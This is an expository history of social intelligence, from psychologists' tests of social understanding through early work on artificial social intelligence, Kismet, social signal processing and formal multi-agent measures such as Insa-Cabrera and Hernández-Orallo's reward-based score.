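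These correlations suggest that the three abilities are distinct but related, as Weis and Süß had hoped. Weis later wrote that the study also supported a general factor of social intelligence. But a general factor with loadings of about .68 for knowledge, .62 for memory and .73 for understanding reproduces the three correlations exactly, and one could be fitted just as well to almost any three positive correlations of similar size. The researchers would have needed at least a fourth facet to test the general factor.

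The evidence for the knowledge facet was also weaker than it looked. All three of its measures were parts of one questionnaire, the Tacit Knowledge Inventory for Managers, so they were almost certain to agree with one another. The questionnaire asks people to rate possible actions in business situations, and it covers managing oneself and one's tasks as well as other people. Scores on the performance tests again did not match people's reports of their own social skills.

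Weis and her colleagues then built a new battery, the Magdeburg Test of Social Intelligence. They dropped knowledge and creativity, and measured understanding, memory and perception with written texts, recorded speech, pictures and videos. To make the material realistic, they filmed, recorded and photographed Weis's friends and family in everyday life. In the understanding tasks, test-takers followed eight of these people through a series of scenes and rated each person's feelings, thoughts and relationships with the others present. In the memory tasks, they answered questions about details of social situations. In the perception tasks, they pressed a key as soon as they noticed a specified cue, such as eye contact.

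In *New Findings About Social Intelligence*, Conzelmann, Weis and Süß (2013) report two studies of the battery, with 127 and 190 participants. They found no general factor of social intelligence, and the perception tasks did not form a factor of their own. The memory and perception tasks were systematically related to academic intelligence, but understanding was separate from it.

Weis reports that social understanding correlated .00 with academic reasoning in one study and .14 in the other, which is hard to reconcile with Wechsler's view. Social memory correlated .42 and then .67 with ordinary memory, so remembering things about people seems to depend largely on having a good memory. Social understanding and social memory correlated .35 and .20, down from .45 in the test of the 2005 model. The facets seemed to have less in common as the material improved, though the samples and tests had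 also changed.

The results for understanding were the most promising. Its tasks were reasonably reliable in the second study (.75 to .85), so their low correlations with reasoning can't be due to random error alone. But understanding did not correlate as expected with a test of sensitivity to nonverbal behaviour, which should have measured something similar. Psychologists had long struggled to show that tests of social understanding measured anything besides academic intelligence. These tasks evidently did, but it was still unclear what they measured.

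Scores on the understanding tasks may partly reflect how test-takers used the seven-point scale. Test-takers scored well if their ratings were close to those that the filmed people had given themselves, and Cronbach had shown that such scores mix insight with habits of using the scale. Someone who always stays near the middle might do fairly well on every scenario, and the scores would then be reliable without showing much understanding.

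Another method is to count the most common answer among the test-takers as correct. Weis found that scores by the two methods correlated between .31 and .78, with the weakest agreement for written material, so the choice of method can change who scores highest. Scoring by the most common answer also penalises people who notice what most others miss. Austin and Saklofske similarly argue that the majority may well be wrong about subtle social problems.

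Researchers are still working on this. The Chair for Methods and Psychological Assessment at the University of Wuppertal, in its research account *Social Understanding*, describes finding and justifying the correct answer as one of the main challenges for tests of this kind. The person in the film can also give a wrong answer. Ruth's new colleague might have been too proud to admit that the joke hurt him and said he was amused. Ruth would then have lost marks for correctly judging that he was hurt.

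## 1994 to 2006: the first work on artificial social intelligence

### Artificial intelligence for sociologists

Psychologists were still arguing about how to measure social intelligence in people when other researchers began writing about it in machines. These researchers called it artificial social intelligence, but they didn't all mean the same thing by the term.

In May 1993, seven researchers met at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois to discuss what AI could do for sociology. In *Artificial Social Intelligence* (*Annual Review of Sociology*, 1994), Bainbridge, Brent and colleagues applied the title phrase to AI techniques that sociologists use to study society. These included expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists, and genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best.

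The sociologists believed that these techniques had already inspired new theories and made some existing ones more rigorous. They had high hopes of using the techniques to analyse written texts and retrieve data from the coming "Global Information Infrastructure". They were less sure that the techniques could compete with conventional statistics, but suggested that these might lift sociology out of stagnation.

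A program of this kind doesn't have to get on with anyone. It might sort ten thousand complaint letters by subject without having to answer any of them tactfully. If it has either facet of social intelligence, it has the cognitive one, and its subject matter is closer to what Dewey wanted pupils to understand than to what a foreman needs to know about his crew. Bainbridge and colleagues offered evidence about what sociologists had gained, and weren't trying to show that a machine had any social ability of its own.

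A year later the roboticist Kerstin Dautenhahn used the phrase in that sense. In *Getting to know each other* (Dautenhahn, 1995), she proposed societies of robots that would know one another as individuals. She suggested that experiments start with how robots could collect and use "body images" through imitation. She also argued that robots might need social intelligence before they could live and work among people.

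### Lemurs, apes and a lying baboon

Dautenhahn took her inspiration from research on primates. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, primate intelligence evolved to solve social problems and only later extended to other kinds of problem.

Alison Jolly had suggested something like this in 1966, after studying lemurs in Madagascar. They lived in groups much as monkeys do but were far less clever with objects. She concluded that complicated social life could have come first and that cleverness with objects had evolved within it.

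Nicholas Humphrey developed the idea in 1976. Apes could solve difficult problems in the laboratory, but finding food in the wild didn't seem to require so much intelligence. Humphrey thought the hard problems came from other apes. A rival may change its plans in response to what an ape does, so the ape has to think ahead, rather as a chess player does.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten called the idea Machiavellian intelligence in their 1988 book of that name. In one of their best-known observations, a young baboon came across an adult female digging up food, looked around and screamed. His mother, who outranked the other female, chased her away, and he ate the food. He may have understood that his mother would think he was under attack, or he may simply have learned that screaming near another baboon's food often gets him the food.

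Thorndike wanted to know why one foreman handles people better than another, whereas these primatologists wanted to know why monkeys and apes are so intelligent. Their hypothesis could be true even if all humans had the same social ability, which would leave employers no differences to test for. People could also differ greatly in social ability even if primate intelligence had evolved for finding fruit.

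The early papers on robots and software agents drew on the primatologists and hardly at all on Thorndike. Dautenhahn's *Ants don't have Friends* (1997) lists fourteen references, including Byrne and Whiten's book, a social psychology textbook and several works on robots, but nothing by Thorndike, Vernon, Jolly or Humphrey. The hypothesis evidently reached her through Byrne and Whiten. A call for participation in a symposium that Dautenhahn chaired, circulated by Sloman as *CFP "Socially Intelligent Agents" AAAI FSS97* (1997), mentions recent work in primatology, developmental psychology and sociology, but none of the psychologists' tests. Jolly was a plenary speaker at a 2005 convention on social intelligence in animals, robots and agents, according to the *Proceedings of the Joint Symposium on Virtual Social Agents* (2005), published by AISB, a British society for AI research.

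Authors who don't cite Thorndike may still have heard of him, but their arguments don't depend on his work. The roboticists therefore started without the benefit of what psychologists had learned over seventy years about how easily a test of social intelligence ends up measuring something else.

The hypothesis also changed as others took it up. One workshop description in the AISB volume presents it as the idea that intelligence evolved where cooperation was the key to survival. The baboon who tricked his mother is a poor example of that version, because he used deception rather than cooperation.

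Dautenhahn went further than the primatologists when she suggested that the hypothesis might be a general principle that also applies to artificial systems. Even if primates did become intelligent by dealing with one another, engineers needn't follow the same route. IBM's Deep Blue, which had no social abilities, beat the world chess champion in 1997. The call that Sloman circulated was more cautious, since it also mentioned the opposing view that social competence rests on more basic abilities for getting around in the physical world. Dautenhahn's practical argument doesn't depend on how intelligence evolved, because a robot that works among people has to deal with them in either case.

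### Why ants don't have friends

*Ants don't have Friends* starts by describing an agent as something that acts to change its relationship to its surroundings. Dogs and ants both do this. A book on a shelf doesn't, although it takes up space, turns yellow in sunlight and burns when it gets too hot. Since ants are agents too, Dautenhahn needed something more than agency to explain why they aren't socially intelligent.

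Dautenhahn argues that ants and bees live in anonymous societies, whose members don't recognise one another as individuals. If a beekeeper removes one bee from a hive, the others don't search for it. Primates live in individualised societies. Because they know one another, they can form attachments and alliances, learn from particular companions, and move up or down in a hierarchy that their genes don't fix. Dautenhahn attributes the intelligence of a well-organised ant colony to the colony, not to the single ant. She owed her paper's title to the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

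The distinction mattered because many researchers at the time were building groups of robots modeled on insects. Twenty identical robots may push a heavy box very well together, but they have no relationships with one another, so an engineer can replace any of them and the rest will carry on as before.

Suppose robot A lends its spare battery to robot B, and B doesn't return it. To treat B differently next time, A has to tell B from the other robots, remember what B did, recall it when they meet again, and act on it. Without recognising individuals, A could learn only that lending batteries is risky, and would have to refuse the honest robots as well.

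Dautenhahn proposed the "autobiographic agent", an agent with a body that keeps reconstructing its own history throughout its life. She drew on Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's view that people remember and understand their experiences as stories, and interpret new ones in terms of old ones. If A later discovers that B's arm was broken on the day the battery was due, it should reinterpret the whole episode and conclude that B was unlucky rather than dishonest, and that perhaps A should have gone to look for B. A simple record would still show that A lent a battery and did not get it back.

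The other requirement was empathy, which Dautenhahn divided into an immediate bodily response to another person and a reconstruction of that person's story. In Ruth's meeting, a colleague might wince at the manager's joke, then remember that the new man has just moved to the country and has already had trouble over his accent. Dautenhahn doubted that an agent could reach the same understanding just by manipulating symbols for beliefs and desires.

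Dautenhahn's main evidence was Antonio Damasio's work with patients with damage to particular areas of the brain. They kept their knowledge and ability to reason, and still knew which behaviour was appropriate in a given situation. But they made poor decisions in their own lives and seemed indifferent to the results. She concluded that people need to feel what the alternatives mean to them, and that this feeling depends on a living body.

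These patients are good evidence that someone can know what to do and still not do it, which is the gap between the two facets. They are weaker evidence about what a robot needs. All of them had living bodies, so having a body was not enough for making good social decisions. The effects of a human brain injury also don't show whether a machine could make such decisions by other means.

Dautenhahn defined human-style social intelligence as the capability "to develop and manage relationships between individualised, autobiographic agents". Through communication, these agents build up shared ways of interacting that help each of them balance its own interests against those of the group. Artificial social intelligence is the same capability in an artificial agent. Thorndike's definition also uses the word "manage", presumably by coincidence, but it refers to managing people rather than relationships.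 The two abilities differ, since a confidence man is very good at managing people but seldom forms lasting relationships.

The definition covers both facets and is hard to meet. However, Dautenhahn also defined socially intelligent agents as those that show "elements" of this intelligence. A telephone program that recognises a returning customer's voice might qualify under that wording, even though it has no body or life story.

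People don't always treat one another as individuals. Dautenhahn cites Robin Dunbar's estimate that a person can maintain stable relationships with only about 150 others. In larger groups, people rely on roles, uniforms and standard greetings. For example, most passengers can deal with a bus driver they have never seen before. A robot might therefore manage much of ordinary social life without recognising anyone, and would need to recognise individuals mainly when it met the same people repeatedly.

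She also noted that humans are violent as well as sociable, and asked whether it was naive to imagine agents with human-style social intelligence only as helpful friends.

### Adopting another agent's goal

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, who worked on software agents in Rome, gave the phrase another meaning. They asked what an agent must represent about other agents to act socially at all.

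Castelfranchi's *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997) distinguishes weak from strong social action. Weak social action is based on beliefs about another agent's mind. For example, Ruth may book the large meeting room for eleven because she thinks her manager wants it at ten. Strong social action is based on goals about the other agent's mind or actions. If Ruth tells her manager the projector is broken so that he will stop wanting the room, she is trying to change what he believes and wants.

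Agents have reason to do this because they depend on one another. In *Artificial social intelligence*, Conte (1999) gives the definition of dependence she and Castelfranchi used, in which agent x depends on agent y for a goal p when x lacks an action or resource needed to achieve p and y has it. Castelfranchi treats delegating and adopting goals as the basic ingredients of exchange and cooperation.

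Suppose Ruth has to visit a client on Tuesday but is on a factory floor, where she can't buy a train ticket. Her software assistant can buy one for her.

1. Ruth has the goal of getting a ticket. She lacks access to the booking system, which the assistant has, so she depends on the assistant for this goal.
2. She asks the assistant to buy the ticket. Her own goal is now partly about the assistant, because she wants it to take on the task.
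3. The assistant forms the belief that Ruth wants a ticket for Tuesday.
4. It adopts her goal, which means that it now aims for Ruth to have the ticket because she wants it.
5. Ruth writes that a colleague is driving her. The assistant no longer believes that she wants a ticket, and drops the goal.

The last step separates adopting a goal from merely having the same one. A railway company's sales program also has the goal of Ruth having a ticket, but it would go on advertising the 9.15 after she had found a lift and no longer wanted one. Adoption doesn't have to be kind, since an agent can adopt a goal out of affection, for payment or because it shares an interest in the result.

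The example becomes harder if the client moves the meeting to Wednesday before the assistant has bought anything. An assistant that follows its instructions exactly will buy a useless ticket. One that considers why Ruth wanted to travel may buy a ticket for Wednesday, but she could have a hospital appointment that day. Conte calls going beyond the user's explicit request "overhelp", and she saw that it requires the assistant to know about goals the user hasn't mentioned. Asking Ruth about every step would make the assistant hardly worth having, but it may do a lot of damage while trying to help if it never asks.

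To solve this, Conte asked when people trust one another. Ruth will trust the assistant with this task if she believes that it can do the task, has adopted her goal, intends to carry the task out, and will keep to that intention. For a more open task, such as "sort out my trip", she also needs to believe that it won't harm her other goals. A trustworthy assistant must therefore be able to judge the limits of its knowledge and consult her when it reaches them.

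Both of them treated social intelligence as a property of an individual agent. Conte rejected the view that it emerges from a whole system of agents, but that view has survived. Tennenholtz and Madmon (2026), in *Artificial Social Intelligence*, use the phrase in a research programme for entire "AI ecosystems". Conte also pointed out that programmers can make agents follow a convention by building it in as a fixed constraint. The agents then behave in an orderly way without any social intelligence, rather like ants. Agents with more autonomy have to represent the convention and decide whether to obey it.

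Conte objected just as firmly to treating social intelligence as a virtue. An agent can use it to communicate and cooperate, but also to deceive, manipulate and exploit. She defined the field as the study and building of agents that can "reason upon and modify their own and others' mental states" to interact. (The published sentence says "Artificial Intelligence", but the section it appears in is about artificial social intelligence.) Reasoning about minds and modifying them closely resembles Thorndike's "understand and manage", though she cites neither him nor any other psychologist of social intelligence.

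Her definition therefore covers both facets, but her theory covers what an agent must represent in much more detail than how to handle people well. Conte lists the questions that an assistant faces when it sees its user making a mistake, such as whether to warn the user at once, how often to mention past errors, and whether to express emotion. She doesn't answer them, and Ruth got this sort of question wrong. Conte supported her case by analysing what existing agents lacked, and didn't test whether agents built on her theory would do better.

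Later work on agents tended to model one part of social intelligence at a time. Norling (2016), in *Don't Lose Sight of the Forest*, complained that researchers had used the term "social intelligence" for thirty years while modelling only parts of it, such as norms or trust. She went back to Vernon's definition and used it to sketch an agent with a self-image, a set of norms and models of other people's minds. Vernon's definition doesn't mention trust, so she assumed that it was implicit in the details.

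Vernon's "susceptibility to stimuli" from a group was ambiguous, and Norling also made it much more like an ability. In her version, a socially intelligent person recognises social cues and responds to them. Her proposal was a sketch, and she offered no evidence that the parts of Vernon's definition belong together, which Vernon's own data had given her little reason to expect.

### Having social intelligence or seeming to have it

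The organisers of the 1997 symposium planned a game to test artificial agents. Groups of people would work with software agents on a shared task that required negotiating and making commitments. Afterwards the groups would consider whether they had reached the goal and how long it took. They would also consider how aggressive the discussion had been, whether people had accepted the agents' contributions, and whether the agents had helped or hindered the group.

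This was much closer to what Thorndike had asked for than any of the written tests, but the results would still have been hard to interpret, because a program might do well just by joining a friendly group. The organisers called it only a first step towards a method and arranged a "Zoo" for systems that couldn't take part.

In the call that Sloman circulated, the organisers also warned against merely copying the outward signs of human social behaviour. People react in so many ways that no programmer could put all the right responses in a table for an agent to look up. The organisers accepted that a shallow imitation might succeed for narrow purposes, as in some kinds of entertainment. In more open situations, they thought an agent would need to reproduce the mechanisms behind the behaviour.

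By contrast, Per Persson, Jarmo Laaksolahti and Peter Lönnqvist argued in *Understanding Socially Intelligent Agents* (2001) that the technology's ultimate purpose was to give users an impression of social intelligence, and that simulating it was not an end in itself. They therefore wanted designers to study the everyday assumptions people use to make sense of one another and of fictional characters. They described several fairly independent levels of this understanding, which the table illustrates with an invented robot receptionist.

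| Level | What a visitor might think |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | "It should turn round when I speak." |
| Primitive psychology | "Its battery is low, so it wants to recharge." |
| Folk psychology | "It went to the door because it thought someone was there." |
| Traits | "It's very patient." |
| Social roles | "A receptionist shouldn't comment on my coat." |
| Empathy | "I felt sorry for it when that man shouted." |

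Because the levels are fairly independent, the robot could succeed at one and fail at another. For example, it might seem patient but make personal remarks. A designer can therefore find out where the impression fails without settling whether the robot really understands anything. The framework was a way of analysing how users understand agents, not evidence that any particular agent had social intelligence.

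Both views appear in the 2005 AISB proceedings. One workshop explored the idea that designers should focus on the features that make an agent "appear to have social intelligence". Another assumed that agents can function properly with one another only if they understand each other's mental states and how their own actions will affect them.

The impression matters more for the behavioural facet than for the cognitive one. If Ruth tries to comfort her colleague and he feels insulted, she has failed, whatever she meant. Whether a person or a machine has comforted him depends partly on how he takes it. But if Ruth tries to work out why he is laughing, whether she is right doesn't depend on what he thinks of her.

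A longer and less predictable conversation is a better test of a program than a short one. Suppose a program answers "That must have been hard" whenever someone mentions their accent. If the new colleague describes the meeting, he may feel that the program understands him. If he then says, "My accent got me a part in a play," the same answer will spoil that impression. The AISB workshop organisers noted that most studies of animated conversational characters found that interactions lasted no more than a few turns, which is hardly enough to reveal this kind of failure.

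A lasting impression of social intelligence doesn't prove that a machine has it, because people contribute so much to the impression. Dautenhahn mentions software pets, which could "die" if their owners didn't look after them. Children could become addicted to these pets, and people were already discussing whether such toys exploit the human instinct to care for others. The children's attachment was real, but it was evidence of their own social abilities rather than the pets'.

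### Kismet

Cynthia Breazeal built the best-known robot of this period, Kismet, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. Kismet was a head with large eyes and movable eyebrows, ears and lips. Breazeal modelled its interactions with people on those between a baby and its caregiver, and described the work in *Designing Sociable Robots* (2002).

Kismet had three drives: for company, for stimulation by things such as toys, and for rest. The program was designed to keep each drive within a comfortable range. If nobody had come near for a while, the drive for company grew stronger and the robot looked for a face. If someone overstimulated Kismet by waving a toy too close, it drew back with an expression of displeasure. People usually responded by moving the toy away, which brought the drive back into range. The robot regulated its own state by getting a person to act, without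 needing to infer what that person was thinking.

Kismet also responded to tone of voice. Its program used features such as the pitch and energy of speech to distinguish praise, scolding, soothing and attempts to get the robot's attention. It didn't understand the words, so an insult spoken in a warm, rising voice would have produced a pleased expression. Kismet replied in babble and paused to let the other person speak.

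In Breazeal's small studies, people who met the robot could often tell which emotion its face was meant to express, and those who praised or scolded it could see from its reaction whether it had recognized the praise or scolding. They also adjusted to its pace, so that their exchanges came to look like turn-taking in a conversation. This was finally a machine that dealt with real people through face, voice and gesture, as Thorndike had wanted. But the adults were doing much of the adjusting, as they do with babies, and a smooth exchange with a patient adult shows less about the robot's skill than one with an adult who is tired or busy.

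Kismet was strongest in the behavioural facet. On the cognitive side, it could pick up a few cues, such as a face or an angry tone, but it had no theory of mind and couldn't have worked out why someone was laughing. Breazeal distinguished robots that merely encourage people to treat them as social beings from sociable robots, which take part in interaction to satisfy goals of their own. Kismet's drives were a step towards sociable robots, since they led it to seek out company unprompted. But Kismet kept no history of the people it met, so it didn't have friends by Dautenhahn's standard either.

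## 2007 to 2023: social signals, a formal measure and AI team-mates

### Social signals

Kismet's program distinguished praise from scolding by features such as the pitch and energy of a voice. By 2007 such work was called social signal processing, which Alex Pentland used that year as the title of an article for engineers. In a 2009 survey of the field, Alessandro Vinciarelli, Maja Pantic and Hervé Bourlard described the core of social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage the social signals of the person one is communicating with.

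This definition keeps both of Thorndike's verbs but applies them to signals rather than people. Engineers can record signals with a camera or a microphone, but this leaves out whatever a person isn't showing at the moment. No sensor in the meeting room could have detected that Ruth's new colleague has only just moved to the country, which helps to explain why the joke hurt.

Jessica Williams, Stephen Fiore and Florian Jentsch distinguish cues from signals in *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* (2022). A cue is something observable about a person, such as a raised voice. A signal is what a cue, or a combination of cues, means in context. They list five kinds of cue, which the table applies to the new colleague.

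| Kind of cue | What it covers | In the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Paralinguistic | tone of voice and sounds that aren't words | his laugh starts late |
| Facial expression | position and movement of the facial muscles | his smile vanishes abruptly |
| Gaze | where the eyes are pointing | he looks at the table |
| Kinematics | posture and movement of the body | his shoulders stiffen |
| Proxemics | distance from other people | he edges his chair away from the manager |

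A program that watched the meeting would get from sensor to attitude roughly like this:

1. A camera and a microphone record the room.
2. The program finds the people in the recording and works out which voice belongs to which face.
3. It extracts cues. The colleague began laughing half a second after everyone else, and he was looking at the table.
4. It combines the cues into a signal, in this case embarrassment rather than amusement.
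5. It uses the context to infer his attitude. The joke was about his accent and came from his manager, so he probably dislikes it but doesn't want to object.

Anyone can check the cues against the recording, but not the embarrassment or the dislike. A man who had been reading his notes and missed the joke might also laugh late and lower his eyes. Words can mislead a program too. In an example from Williams and colleagues, someone says they are confused while rolling their eyes. A program that relied on the words would miss the sarcasm and start explaining the task.

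Engineers need examples with correct answers to train such a program, and people usually supply those answers. Williams and colleagues describe work in which Best and colleagues had people identify social cues while judging others' mental states, then used the results to train programs to make similar judgments. A program trained this way learns what observers think a laugh means, which may differ from what the person laughing meant. Weis had the same difficulty when she scored answers by majority.

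Kachur and colleagues trained a program to predict personality from 28,230 photographs of faces, using questionnaires that the 11,292 people in the photographs had filled in about themselves. The program's predictions are therefore judged against how people describe themselves, which isn't always how they behave.

Programs can send signals as well as read them. Fiore and colleagues found that the way a robot kept or closed its distance from people changed how much they perceived it as a social presence. But managing a person takes more than managing a signal, since Ruth could have spoken in a soothing voice and still said the wrong thing.

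According to Williams and colleagues, programs in 2022 handled words much better than body language, which most researchers still coded by hand. Therefore, even the cognitive facet, on which engineers had made the most progress, was incomplete.

The computer scientist Ana Paiva also starts from signals in her definition in *Artificial Social Intelligence*, but she adds taking part in interactions, forming relationships, adapting to others and showing social responsibility. Dewey would have put social responsibility under social interests, and Thorndike's confidence man would not meet that part of the definition.

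### Social intelligence as a score

In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) returned to Thorndike's definition, which refers to men and women, boys and girls. They wanted one that would cover any agent, whether human, animal or machine. They objected that the definitions of Thorndike, Moss and Hunt, and Vernon all depend on terms that also need defining, so a tester cannot work out from any of them what to measure.

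(They quote Vernon's list as ending with insight into "friends and of strangers", where Norling and others have only strangers. If theirs is the original wording, Vernon's definition covers friends too, and it fits his experiments better than the shorter version does.)

Their solution was to measure how well an agent performs among other agents. Performance means reward, a number that the environment gives each agent after every step, like points in a game. Competitive social intelligence is the ability to perform best when other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence is the ability to perform best when agents share rewards. Agents are on the same team if they receive identical rewards at every step. Some environments, such as football, require both kinds of social intelligence.

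This definition keeps the behavioural facet and drops the cognitive one. An agent may do well by understanding the others or by any other means. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also exclude traits such as generosity and extroversion unless they improve performance, so a very sociable agent that earns little reward isn't socially intelligent. Moss and Hunt, who defined social intelligence as the ability to get along with others, might have disagreed. The definition also omits Thorndike's word "wisely", so what counts as acting wisely depends on the choice of rewards. If the rewards in Ruth's meeting depended only on finishing by eleven, her remark might not have reduced her reward.

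The full definition is

Υ = Σ_μ w_M(μ) Σ_i w_S(i, μ) Σ_l w_L(l) R_i(μ[l ← π])

where each Σ means "add up over all the possibilities".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ | the social intelligence of the tested agent |
| π | the tested agent |
| M and μ | the set of environments, and one environment from it |
| w_M(μ) | how much that environment counts |
| i | the position the agent takes in the environment, such as goalkeeper |
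| w_S(i, μ) | how much that position counts |
| Π and l | the set of possible partners and opponents, and one line-up of them with position i left empty |
| w_L(l) | how much that line-up counts |
| μ[l ← π] | the environment with the tested agent in the empty position |
| R_i | the average reward the agent can expect in position i |

In words, the tester puts the agent into every environment, in every position and with every line-up, and takes a weighted average of its rewards. There may be infinitely many combinations, so a practical test uses a sample of them.

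One of their games, the prisoner's dilemma, is simple enough to work out by hand. The police question two suspects separately, and each suspect can either blame the other or cooperate by refusing to. The rewards range from −1 for the longest sentence to 1 for the shortest.

| | The other cooperates | The other blames |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | .33 | −1 |
| Agent blames | 1 | −.33 |

The suspects play this game many times, and each can see what the other did in the last round. Suppose there are two kinds of partner. Trusters always cooperate. Grudgers cooperate until someone blames them, and then blame that agent for the rest of the game.

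An agent that always blames gets 1 in every round with a truster. With a grudger it gets 1 in the first round and −.33 in every later round, so its average over a long game is close to −.33. An agent that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move gets .33 in every round with either kind of partner, because neither ever blames it. With one environment and two equivalent positions, only the partners' weights matter.

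| Partners | Agent that always blames | Agent that copies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% trusters, 20% grudgers | .80 × 1 + .20 × (−.33) = .73 | .33 |
| 20% trusters, 80% grudgers | .20 × 1 + .80 × (−.33) = −.06 | .33 |

The blaming agent has more than twice the copying agent's social intelligence among the trusters but less than the copying agent's among the grudgers, although neither agent has changed. Similarly, the confidence man does well in a town where people keep trusting him and badly in one where they remember what he did.

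For this reason Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call social intelligence a relative property. A score of .73 can't be interpreted unless the tester states who the other agents were, what they were all doing and how much each case counted. Psychologists' tests also depend on such choices, though this is easier to overlook. In Lawrence Stricker's test, people answered one subordinate on videotape, and different people might have scored well with another subordinate. Thorndike's factory owner could make a test more useful to him by giving the most weight to the sort of men who work in his factory.

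The choice of weights also affects the argument over Wechsler's view that social intelligence is general intelligence applied to people. The formula allows environments with room for only one agent. If a tester gave those all the weight, Υ would measure how well an agent solves problems alone. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept that the difference between social and general intelligence depends on such choices, so on their account Wechsler's claim about people is partly a claim about the test.

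### Two mazes and five games

A test with more than one agent isn't necessarily social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate but identical mazes. The tester could give both agents the average of their rewards, as if they were a team, or give one a gain whenever the other loses. Their scores would then depend on each other, but neither agent would have any reason to know that the other existed.

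To exclude such cases, they measure how much an agent's behaviour changes when the tester changes its partners (action dependency) and how much its rewards change (reward dependency). In the mazes there is no action dependency, because nothing that happens in one maze can affect a move in the other.

The invented test with trusters and grudgers has the same weakness. The blaming agent blames every partner, and the copying agent cooperates with every partner because it only meets ones that cooperate with it. The test therefore doesn't show whether either agent could behave differently with different partners. If the tester added a partner that always blames, the copying agent would start blaming too, which would reveal the difference between the agents.

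They also wanted a test to reward anticipating what others will do, which brings part of the cognitive facet back in. For competition, their measure is

½ × (reward against a particular agent − reward against an agent that acts at random)

The idea is that nobody can anticipate random moves, so an agent that does better against a purposeful opponent has presumably worked out what the opponent is trying to do. But the blaming agent, which would blame any partner, gets an anticipation benefit of about .33 without anticipating anything, because it scores 1 against a truster and about .33 against a random partner. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo offer the measure only as an approximation, and it seems to measure how profitable a partner is at least as much as how well the agent understands that partner.

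A good test must also separate better agents from worse ones and rank them consistently, which is impossible if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Most importantly, it must be valid. It has to cover enough situations that a specialist in one game can't excel, and it mustn't reward abilities that have nothing to do with other agents. This last condition is close to what Campbell and Fiske called discriminant validity.

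They examined five well-known games and judged none of them valid as a test of social intelligence.

| Game | What happens | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | one player wins if two coins match, the other if they differ | it involves only competition, and a random player does equally well against anyone |
| Prisoner's dilemma | as above | it has no teams within which to cooperate |
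| Predator-prey | three predators chase one prey on a small grid | predators that coordinate well always win, so it can't separate good players from excellent ones |
| Pac-Man | one player collects pills and avoids ghosts | ghosts that cooperate well win too easily |
| RoboCup Soccer | two teams of robots play football | it also tests whether players can predict where the ball will go |

For the first three games they derived the ranges of most of the properties mathematically, and for the other two they estimated them. They settled validity by argument, without comparing agents' scores with any other evidence of social ability. This is reasonable for rejecting a game, because some features that make a game unsuitable, such as football's use of a ball, are obvious without data. Accepting a test would also require evidence that an agent's scores in one suitable game predict how it does in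 another.

Their properties don't include language. An agent can send messages through its moves, but the test has no built-in language, because any particular one would make it less universal. This is a serious limitation, since Thorndike's foreman manages mostly by talking and Ruth's mistake was a single sentence.

### Norms, habits and the culture of others

Other researchers started from how people are expected to behave, which an average reward doesn't capture. In 2016, Norling called for a model of the whole of social intelligence and argued that anyone who models norms but ignores trust should at least know how leaving it out will affect the results. To see whether her sketch of such a model could include trust, she took an existing theory in which a buyer's trust rises whenever the seller ships the goods and falls whenever the seller doesn't. Nearly all of the theory fitted into the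 part of the agent that represents its own relationships. She considered this a thought experiment and admitted that it did not yet show how trust affects the other parts.

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2018), in *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices*, cite Thorndike for the view that social intelligence is the ability to act wisely in a world that we share with others. Thorndike's phrase was "in human relations", and the change suits their purpose. They were building simulated people to study social problems, and drew on a sociological theory that describes social life in terms of practices such as commuting, greeting and dining. On this theory, a practice is social mainly because many people have similar ideas about it. People can therefore share a practice, such as showering, even if they perform it alone.

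Their model gives an agent a set of activities. Each activity is linked to cues that trigger it by habit, such as a place or an object, and to values that give a reason for choosing it, such as comfort. For every view of an activity, the agent has one number for how far it holds the view and another for how far it thinks others hold it. An agent might find driving tedious (.9) but think that hardly anybody agrees (.2).

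Their example is a couple, Bob and Alice. Bob usually drives the children to school and then goes on to work. He has recently begun to care more about the environment, but he drives out of habit and so has no occasion to think about it. One rainy day the children are away, and Alice asks whether he would like to take the train with her. She reasons that people who take their children to school by car normally drive on to work, and that without the children Bob will reconsider. He does, and agrees to take the train.

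Alice has understood Bob and, in a friendly way, managed him, but the model covers only part of her side of this. Mercuur and colleagues leave out beliefs about particular people because, they argue, knowing what people in general think is enough in most situations. That is often true, and most of us can greet a stranger without any beliefs about that particular person. But the omission limits Alice to what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy, so she could not allow for the possibility that Bob, unlike most drivers, hates trains.

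They also left the course of an interaction for later work. They implemented the model in software and showed how the commuting example fits into it. This is evidence that the model is consistent and workable, but not that it predicts what commuters do. They took the phrase about acting wisely from Thorndike, but their model represents what an agent knows before it acts. Weis and Süß had similarly treated behaviour as a result of social intelligence.

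*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) draws on developmental psychology, chiefly the work of Michael Tomasello and Jerome Bruner. Much AI research had put agents together to see what conventions they would invent. Kovač and colleagues instead wanted to study agents that could enter an existing culture, as children do when they learn the language and customs around them.

They took three groups of skills from Tomasello: working out what others see and sharing attention with them, communicating by pointing and then by language, and learning by imitation. They took the ideas of formats and scaffolding from Bruner. A format is a routine with a fixed structure, such as peekaboo, in which a child can learn what to expect. Scaffolding is help that an adult gives at first and gradually withdraws. The adults who adapted to Kismet's pace gave it this kind of help, but Kismet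 could not learn to manage with less.

The SocialAI School is a set of software tools for building small grid worlds where an agent meets scripted characters. An experimenter might put an apple in one of two boxes and have a character point to the right one. An agent that learns to open that box may have understood the pointing, or it may have learned only that boxes near an outstretched arm contain apples. The experimenter can then replace the boxes with levers. If the agent still goes where the character points, it has learned something more general. Kovač and colleagues ran experiments of this type and also tested whether an agent that has learned one role in a joint task can take over its partner's. They used agents that learn from rewards and, in a further case study, language models.

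This separates real understanding from a habit that happens to work more carefully than most written tests do. It is far from Thorndike's approach in other ways. He was interested in how adults differ, whereas Tomasello's skills are ones that nearly all children acquire. A scripted character also can't take offence in a way its programmer didn't foresee. Kovač and colleagues presented the tools as a first step and did not intend them as a benchmark.

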